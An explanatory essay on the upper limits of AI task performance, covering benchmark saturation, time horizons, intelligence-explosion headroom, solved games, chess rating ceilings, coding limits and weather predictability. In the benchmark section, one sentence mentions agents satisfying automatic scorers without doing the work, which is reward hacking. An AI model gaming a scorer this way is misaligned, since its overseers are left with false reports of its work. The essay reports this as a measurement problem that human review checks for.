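# Upper limits on AI task performance and how far AI capability could improve

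## What it means for a task to have an upper limit

The upper limit of a task is the best result that any person or machine could achieve on it. Some limits are easy to reach. A child who can add gets the right sum, and no greater intelligence could improve on it. On other tasks, such as designing drugs or proving theorems, nobody knows the best possible result, and people appear to be far from it. So how far artificial intelligence (AI) could improve varies greatly from task to task.

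Performance here means how well a system does a task by some stated measure, such as the share of games it wins or questions it answers correctly. The *theoretical limit* is the best performance any system could reach, given the rules of the task and the information available. The *practical limit* is the best performance a system could reach with the data, computing power, time and access to the world that it will really have. *Headroom* is the distance between a limit and a stated level of performance, usually that of the best humans or the best current AI.

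Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has a theoretical limit that ordinary people reach. A game lasts at most nine moves, and two players who make no mistakes always draw. An adult who has learned to block and to avoid a few traps plays that well, so there is no room to improve on human play. Chess also has a best way to play, but nobody knows what it is. Computer programs now routinely beat the strongest grandmasters, so best play must lie far beyond any human. A program that searched every line of chess to its end would reach the theoretical limit, but no foreseeable computer could finish the search. A practical limit is the best play that a program can achieve in a few minutes per move on hardware that someone can build.

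Intelligence alone does not lift a theoretical limit. Even the best possible guesser of fair coin tosses is right half the time. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favour the other side, and might fail to predict chaotic systems.

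### How much better depends on the scale

Suppose an AI system completes 90% of the tasks its user gives it, and later versions complete 99% and then 99.9%. The failure rate falls from one in 10 tasks to one in 100 and then one in 1,000. Each step cuts the failure rate by a factor of 10, or one *order of magnitude* (OOM), although the second step raises the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 9 for the first.

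An AI that succeeds at 99.9% of tasks can raise its success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but its average number of tasks per failure can still grow without limit. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. Someone who asks for a single restaurant recommendation will hardly notice an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, but a company that chains 100 steps together, each of which has to succeed, will. If the steps fail independently, the whole job succeeds about once in 38,000 tries when each step is 90% reliable, 37% of the time at 99%, and 90% of the time at 99.9%.

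Ord follows this to its end point. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Ord describes an AI system whose mean time between failures rises to infinity by a certain date. On a graph the curve goes vertical, which mathematicians call a singularity, yet all that has happened is that the system's reliability has reached 100%. An invented series shows how ordinary the underlying progress can be. Let the failure rate start at 10% and fall by one percentage point a month:

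| Month | Success rate | Tasks attempted per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | no failures |

The success rate rises linearly to 100%, while the number of tasks per failure takes five months to double and then grows without bound in the last month. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one. He grants that many systems never quite reach 100%, but a system that does is not paradoxical.

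Chess ratings are similarly ambiguous. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, every 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its rating therefore rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Ord finds it unclear which better describes the program's improvement.

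The best-known measure of general AI progress, the 50% time horizon, needs the same care. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it uses their completion times as the measure of difficulty. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Success rates can still differ widely between tasks of about that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

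Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor can also be much harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software and research tasks. METR also put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

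Ord likens the time horizon to a mean time between failures. If the time horizon were infinite, the system would do tasks like those in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity, and even on computer work, another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation.

### When the test runs out before the task does

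A school arithmetic test cannot distinguish a good pupil from a professor of mathematics, because both get everything right. AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, have the same problem once models become good enough. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot. Without enough failures, METR cannot set an upper bound on the model's ability.

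By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that AI models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced that January were eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human completion times are more often guessed, rather than measured, for long tasks than for shorter ones. In May METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The 16-hour threshold reflects the tasks METR had and does not indicate an upper limit on software engineering ability.

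Nobody can determine the limit from the trend either. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, so one could in principle fit such a curve to the data and estimate the limit from where it flattens. METR rejects this fit for its own data because it had seen no slowing. It notes that when only the rising part of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce very different plateaus.

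*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations in November. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Much of the old set of tasks had become too easy for models, but they still had not reached human level on related work that requires judgement.

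A full score therefore shows the minimum a model can do and leaves its upper limit unknown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network as a hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI stressed that such results show minimum capabilities.

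Twelve out of twelve is also a loose measure of reliability. A system with a true success rate of only 78% would succeed all twelve times in about one of every twenty such tests. Testers would need about 300 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time. METR does not report a 99% time horizon for a related reason. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

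Broken tasks can also put a false ceiling on a test. If the answer key is wrong for 5 questions in 100, a perfect solver scores 95, and a system that scores 100 has reproduced the errors. A published score of 95% may therefore mean that the system still gets 5% of the questions wrong, or that it answers all of them correctly. Automatic scoring can also overstate performance when an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the work, and METR has human reviewers check suspicious runs for this.

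Real work can remain difficult for AI even when its test scores are high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October AI agents independently completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's because the tasks and models differ. But METR does give a reason to expect lower success on the job. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a particular project.

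Systems that all get full marks on a task can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, were nearly equal in whether they could break into AISI's network. GPT-6 Astra also solved the network in every run that it finished, but took longer and cost more. The newer model's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

### The headroom that an intelligence explosion needs

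The largest claims about future AI concern an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems improve AI and progress becomes very fast as a result. The idea comes from *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), which Ord dates to 1965. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, because that is an intellectual activity too. He concluded that it could design still better machines, and that the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

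This assumes that machines can improve far beyond human ability. Taken literally, Good's definition is impossible to meet, because no machine can far surpass a competent adult at noughts and crosses. His conclusion requires the best humans to be far below the limit on many other important tasks. AI design has to be one of them, with enough room for repeated improvement. If the second or third machine were already close to the best possible design, the sequence would stop with whatever lead over humans it had gained by then. Good's premises do not establish how much room there is.

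Much recent work on the subject instead models *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Ten times as many chips, running software that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result, give 100 times the effective compute, a gain of two orders of magnitude. Some models treat such gains as extra AI workers who can do more AI research. Ord objects that this describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and does not model the growth of intelligence itself. He still regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

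A system can become more efficient without performing any better. If a noughts-and-crosses program became a trillion times more efficient (a gain of 12 OOMs), it would still only draw against a careful adult. Some researchers would count that gain as an increase in intelligence. François Chollet, as Ord reads him, measures intelligence as capability per unit of input, including training data and computation. By that definition, a system could grow more intelligent for a long time without getting any better at a task whose limit it had already reached.

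Increasing effective compute often improves performance on tasks where improvement is still possible, but Ord doubts that it would do so on every task. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can automatically check whether an answer is right. Ord suggests that where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute.

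## Games, codes and algorithms with a known best result

When the rules of a task specify everything that matters, mathematicians can sometimes prove what the best possible result is. The simplest cases are games, such as one in which two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one or two counters takes them and wins. A player who faces three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. A player who faces four or five can win by leaving three. The same reasoning applied to larger piles shows that the player to move loses when the number of counters is a multiple of three and can otherwise win.

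The same backward reasoning works for any finite game of perfect information, in which both players can see everything that has happened. A computer labels the final positions as wins, losses or draws, then the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that every finite two-player game of this kind has a solution if one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess therefore has a best result, but his proof does not show whether it is a win or a draw.

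### Solved games

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to label one by one, so Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) worked from both ends of the game in *Checkers is solved*. They worked backwards to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, and searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions in that database. Checkers suits this approach because players have to capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly. They found that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

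To prove that Black can at least draw, a program has to consider every move by White but only one adequate reply to each, so the forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, or about one in five million of the total. The project still took 18 years, including a break in the late 1990s when the problem was too hard for the computers of the time. The team had first needed seven years to compute all positions with eight or fewer pieces, but in 2001 newer computers did it in a month.

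Checkers is only "weakly solved", meaning a program has a strategy that never loses from the starting position. In a "strongly solved" game, a program can determine the correct result from every legal position. The best human checkers player was already close to the limit, at least in avoiding defeat. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the world champion Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

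Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* gives checkers as an example of a problem on which performance cannot improve once the problem is solved. A player who follows the solution cannot get better at avoiding defeat, but may still be able to beat weaker opponents more often, because several moves can preserve a draw and some of them are harder to answer.

Poker needs a different method because players cannot see each other's cards and good play includes bluffing. The solution to a two-player game like this is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program called Cepheus computed a very close approximation of this equilibrium for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a result first published in 2015.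 Cepheus played against itself and, at each decision point, kept a running total of how much better it would have done with each alternative action, called the regret. It chose actions with higher regret more often. It went through the whole game 1,579 times, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers.

Cepheus is nearly perfect. An ideal opponent who knew its strategy would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the unit of stakes. Even if that opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, a standard statistical test could not distinguish the edge from luck. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially" solved. Between two perfect players, the dealer would win about 88 to 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, so perfect play does not guarantee a profit in the other seat.

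Visitors to a website played millions of hands against Cepheus. Of those who played at least 500 hands, the strongest fifth lost to it by an average of 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the weakest fifth by 225 thousandths. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player. Even the good players on the website were therefore well short of the best possible play, though leading professionals may be closer.

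Poker programs' results against each other could be misleading. The leading programs in the annual computer poker competition beat each other by small margins and appeared to be converging on optimal play, but once researchers could calculate how exploitable each program was, they found that several were far from optimal. Hyperborean 2009 lost only about 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, a later program, but an opponent designed to exploit its weaknesses could have won 441 thousandths per hand.

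### How good perfect chess would be

Nobody has solved chess, but computers have worked backwards from checkmate through every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. In the resulting tables, some seven-piece positions take 545 moves to win. The tables have also shown that experts are further from perfect than they thought, even with four pieces on the board. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes a 1978 challenge in which the grandmaster Walter Browne, with a king and queen, had 50 moves to capture the rook of a computer playing with a king and rook. He failed on his first attempt and, after extensive study, succeeded on the 50th move of his second.

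Each extra piece greatly increases the number of positions to solve. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, some 90 times as many as with seven, according to *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess. Lichess and the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky have published tables for the eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way. These are only 1.3% of the total but about half of the eight-piece positions that arise in real games. The tables confirm that a particular bishop move was the only one that kept the draw at one point in a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match. Analysts had taken about thirty years to reach that conclusion. A game starts with 32 pieces, and Lichess does not expect complete tables for even eight any time soon.

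Estimates of how strong perfect play would be in the full game of chess rely on ratings. Most experts believe that chess is a draw when neither side errs. If so, a strong enough engine (a chess-playing program) will sometimes draw even against a perfect opponent, and those draws limit how high the opponent's rating can go. Suppose an engine rated 3200 draws one game in five against perfect play and loses the rest. It scores 10%, which is a deficit of about 380 points on the Elo scale, so perfect play would be rated about 3580.

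Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who uses ratings to detect cheating in chess, has made the best-known estimates of the rating for perfect play. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), he assumed that slightly randomised versions of the best engines could score at least 10–15% against any opponent, and he put perfect play no higher than 3500 to 3600. The engines need some randomness because an opponent who could predict every move could steer them towards their mistakes. In his later seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan makes the stronger assumption that Stockfish 17, a leading engine, could score 25% against any opponent. No player could then be rated more than about 200 points above it, which would put the ceiling in the 3800s. Regan treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range.

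Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, suggests that chess ratings have a ceiling of around 4000 Elo. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), he argues that a player at that level could always steer the game to a draw. This is a reason for a ceiling, but he does not derive the number from it. A reader who commented on the article favoured 3700 to 3800, based on extrapolating the growing share of draws between stronger engines.

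The best human rating is well below all of these figures. Magnus Carlsen led the December 2026 rating list with 2804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*. The engine ratings below come from Regan's slides, *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*.

| Player or estimate | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Carlsen, December 2026 | 2804 |
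| Carlsen's peak, May 2014 | 2882 |
| Komodo Dragon 3.3 | 3529 |
| Stockfish 16 | 3544 |
| Perfect play, Regan in 2017 | at most 3500–3600 |
| Perfect play, Regan in 2025 | 3500–4000 |
| Perfect play, Friedel in 2026 | about 4000 |

If perfect play has a rating between 3500 and 4000, the best human is about 700 to 1,200 points below it, and the engines in the table are at most about 450 points below it. If the rating were 3800, Carlsen could expect about one draw in 150 games against perfect play and no wins.

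These figures are less precise than they look, because engines now play almost entirely against each other and their ratings are only loosely tied to the human scale. In 2017 the best programs had ratings of about 3200 in one engine championship and above 3400 on another rating list. Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play by extending the relationship between players' ratings and their errors down to zero error. His estimates ranged from just under 3200 to over 5000, depending on the data and the method. He warns in his notes that the engine he used to judge the moves was only about 3100 to 3200 in strength, so it could not reliably grade better play.

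Estimates of the ceiling have also risen as engines have improved. In *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a magazine profile, Regan put perfect play at 3600 and thought engines rated 3200 to 3300 were already close. More recently, Stockfish's developers reported gains of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 more for version 19. If those gains add up, the two releases have covered nearly half of the 200 points of possible improvement over Stockfish 17 implied by Regan's argument. But developers usually test engines from openings that favour one side, because balanced openings produce too many draws, and this can make the gains look larger than they would be from the normal starting position.

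Peter Gerdes, a reader of *Truth From Zero?*, raised a more basic objection. A mathematically perfect player only has to avoid spoiling its position, so it might accept an easy draw against a weak opponent. A player seeking the highest possible rating would instead look for the positions where opponents were most likely to go wrong, and with unlimited computing power could find them by simulating those opponents. Regan replied that his assumption covers opponents of every kind, including players like this, and that a program scoring over 90% against randomised Stockfish would refute it. Nobody can test every possible opponent, so the ceiling remains a conjecture.

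The gap between people and machines is much wider in Go and shogi (Japanese chess) than in chess. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, reached a rating more than 1,500 points above the best human. Its successor AlphaZero had a similar lead in shogi, but in chess it was less than 700 points ahead of people. Regan attributes the difference to draws, which are very rare in Go. A stronger Go player can therefore turn a small advantage into a win far more often, so ratings can go higher.

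### Whether a rating is the right scale

The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question whether self-improving machines would produce an intelligence explosion. In a 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, he showed a chart in which computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line since the 1980s, while computing capacity and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially. As an invented example, if every doubling of inputs added 50 rating points, the first 500 points would take a thousandfold increase in inputs, and the next 500 would take another.

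Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines worked the same way. If a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, it would grow roughly as *T* log *T* over time *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. He found this pattern plausible, though he did not claim to know that machine design follows it. He thought that people who predict an intelligence explosion should have to explain why machine design would not follow this pattern.

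His argument depends on treating the Elo rating as the natural measure of chess skill. But when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, so measured by odds, exponential inputs produced exponential outputs. Chess results don't show which scale would suit machine design. The rate of self-improvement depends on how much a better designer speeds up the next round of design, and chess has no such feedback, because winning games does not make computers faster.

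A straight-line trend in chess ratings cannot continue past the limit set by perfect play. Ken Thompson, who wrote the chess program Belle, found in early experiments that searching one ply (a move by one player) deeper added about 200 rating points. A later experiment found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven plies. Regan likewise found that progress in chess ratings flattened over the decades. Forecasts based on such experiments erred in both directions. Around 1990, one group of researchers concluded that deeper search alone would not produce a world-class program in the foreseeable future, while another projected a rating of 3400 for the machine that became Deep Blue. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but was far weaker than a 3400-rated player.

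Matches at odds measure the gap between two players without using ratings. The stronger side starts with less material or gives the opponent extra moves, and the handicap increases until the match is even. In 2007 the engine Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 5½–2½ while starting each game a pawn down. A year later it drew 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili when it gave up a pawn and let him move first. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, by drawing the three games in which it gave up material and winning the one in which it gave him several free opening moves.

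Specialised versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero can now start without a knight and still beat many grandmasters at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Grandmasters do better with more time, and a perfect opponent with an extra knight would almost certainly win every game. Leela wins because people make mistakes, especially when short of time, and over a game those mistakes can outweigh the extra knight. The largest handicap an engine can overcome therefore shows how much human players lose through errors, not that enough skill could overcome any disadvantage.

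### Codes, matrices and hard problems

In some areas of engineering, people have almost reached a proved limit without help from AI. One is sending data over a noisy channel such as a radio link. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every such channel has a maximum rate, its capacity, at which it can carry data with as few errors as one likes. For the standard model of random noise, the capacity is

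C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A channel with a bandwidth of 1 megahertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry 4 million bits per second. Raising the signal to 31 times the noise increases this to only 5 million. No code, however clever, can send data reliably at a higher rate.

Shannon proved that codes close to the limit exist but did not provide practical ones. For decades, engineers' codes needed considerably more power than the theoretical minimum. Turbo codes narrowed the gap to a fraction of a decibel in 1993. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code whose theoretical performance was within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, or about 0.1% in power. In simulations with blocks of 10 million bits, a code of this kind came within 0.04 decibels, or about 1%. Blocks that long cause delay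 and take more computation to decode, so everyday systems use shorter ones and stay further from the limit.

A superhuman engineer could therefore save almost no power by finding a better code for that channel, but might still find faster decoding methods. Changing the task could also bring large gains, which Shannon's limit for a particular channel doesn't rule out. For example, the engineer could use more antennas or compress the data before sending it.

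Much less is known about the limit for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Most of the computation in modern AI is matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and mathematicians soon proved that seven is the minimum for matrices of this size.

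The smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices is not known. The school method takes 64, and applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best, found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It was the first improvement for complex matrices in 56 years, among methods that also work when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix. Proofs rule out fewer than 34, so the minimum could be anywhere from 34 to 48.

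There is also a gap between the best known method and the proven limit for multiplying large matrices. The school method needs about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. By 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.3714. It cannot go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method needs a trillion multiplications, the best exponent gives about 3 billion, and the lower bound is 100 million. In practice the constant factors are so large that nobody uses the methods with the lowest exponents. Yampolskiy points out more generally that constants theorists can ignore may reverse which of two algorithms is faster in real use. A proof that brought the exponent down to 2 might therefore not speed up any program.

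Some problems have a limit that depends on an unproved assumption. In MAX-3SAT, the input is a list of conditions, each with three parts joined by "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The aim is to set each letter to true or false so that as many conditions as possible are satisfied. If each letter is set by a coin flip, a condition fails only when all three parts are false, which happens one time in eight, so coin flips satisfy 87.5% of the conditions on average.

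In 1997 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to beat 87.5% by any fixed margin, however small, even when all the conditions can be satisfied. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in such a time. Almost all computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, greater intelligence would not produce an efficient algorithm with a better guarantee.

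For most practical purposes, Yampolskiy goes too far in concluding that some kinds of problem will always remain only approximately solvable, and that better solutions to them will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. Håstad's result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible input, including the hardest. Engineers routinely solve related problems with millions of variables, because the inputs in practice have structure that a good program can exploit. Better algorithms have greatly extended what such programs can do on the same hardware.

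### Fast programs on a fixed chip

The speed of a program also has a limit once the chip and the computation are fixed. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and a job requires 10^18 of them. The job then takes at least 1,000 seconds. If the existing program takes 5,000 seconds, better programming can make it at most five times as fast.

Memory transfers can lower that limit. If the job must also move 6 × 10^15 bytes between the chip and its memory, at no more than 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, the transfers alone take 2,000 seconds. The greatest possible speed-up is then 2.5 times, with half of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A programmer can exceed this only by changing the computation, for example by reusing data already on the chip or finding a method that needs fewer operations.

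Anthropic compares its models on a task of this kind. It gives each model working code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. All of these figures are Anthropic's own.

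If the faster program does the same job on the same hardware, the original ran at less than 2% of the possible speed. The result does not show how much improvement remains after the 52-fold speed-up, because that depends on how close the new program is to the chip's maximum rate. It also does not show the best that people could do. The human figure of a 4-fold speed-up is for one working day, and a team of specialists with several weeks might achieve much more.

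A job that took 100 minutes would take 25 after a 4-fold speed-up and just under 2 after a 52-fold one. A further 10-fold speed-up would then save less than two minutes per run, although someone who ran the job thousands of times a day would still benefit.

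## Prediction tasks and the uncertainty that cannot be removed

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, a forecaster usually lacks some of the facts that will decide the outcome, so even the best possible forecaster makes mistakes. The *irreducible error* of a prediction task is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the information given.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a standard measure of forecast error for yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry.

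Suppose that, given all the available information, rain has probability p, and the forecaster says q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not contain q, so the forecast cannot change it. The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.22.

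Skill makes little difference to the score in this example. Someone who knows nothing and always forecasts 50% scores 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the best possible forecast. Luck also makes small differences hard to detect. The expected gap between forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only after about 320 such days.

### Why the floor depends on the information

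Irreducible error can fall when the forecaster gets new information. Suppose the forecaster buys a barometer and finds that the chance of rain is 90% on half of the 70% days and 50% on the other half. The best possible scores are then 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. Without the barometer, no forecaster, however intelligent, could have averaged less than 0.21 on those days. An instrument that always revealed whether rain was coming would bring the irreducible error to zero.

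*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues against any fixed division of error into reducible and irreducible parts, because research keeps removing error that once looked permanent. A plateau in accuracy may only mean that everyone is using the same data. To show a theoretical limit, researchers must also explain why no better information could exist before the event.

A predictor can look more accurate than it is if it is tested with information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed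 antibiotics for sepsis, which is information that comes too late for an early warning.

### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

The best-known argument for a limit on prediction comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere eventually develop into very different weather, and no measurement is perfect. In the computer models of his time, small errors doubled every two to four days. If this doubling were the only obstacle, forecasters could predict a few days further ahead each time they halved their measurement errors, without limit.

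Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, concluded that day-to-day weather forecasts have an absolute limit of "a few weeks". Some motions of the air are too small for forecasters to observe or models to represent. Errors in these motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, they cause errors of roughly one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind in the larger weather patterns. Those errors then double every three days, just as they would if they had been present at the start of the forecast. One degree becomes eight after nine more days, and the forecast ends up no better than a random guess at realistic weather.

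*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces the more precise figure of two weeks to a different source, a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who based it on errors doubling every five days. Fuqing Zhang of Penn State and his colleagues tested the limit again in 2019 with two modern global models. Forecasts for the mid-latitudes were then reliable for nine or ten days. The team found that even a nearly perfect model, combined with cutting the error in the starting conditions to a tenth, would add at most five more days. The meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the team's methods. Other simulations have put the limit at about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

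AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours or the next day, and repeat that step to forecast further ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need orders of magnitude less computation. Forecast range has improved much less than efficiency, since the models still lose useful skill after about nine days. Their success also overturned an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed that forecasters would look for a past day closely matching today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns.

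Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used an AI model to challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They ran forecasts with Google DeepMind's GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average than the originals, and every one improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they also adjusted the starting conditions to reduce error over 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days.

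The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim therefore argue that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method finds the adjustments using the weather that followed. When they applied the average adjustment to every forecast, instead of a separate one for each, the error fell by only 1–2%.

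A more accurate starting point should also help other models. Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, and the error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but the result suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating for faults in GraphCast.

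A year later, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions for the same 36 dates. Allowing a separate correction for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. A close fit therefore does not show that the original starting conditions were wrong. Some of the improvement may be overfitting, in which a model matches one case in ways that would not help with others. Vonich and Hakim say this makes them less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

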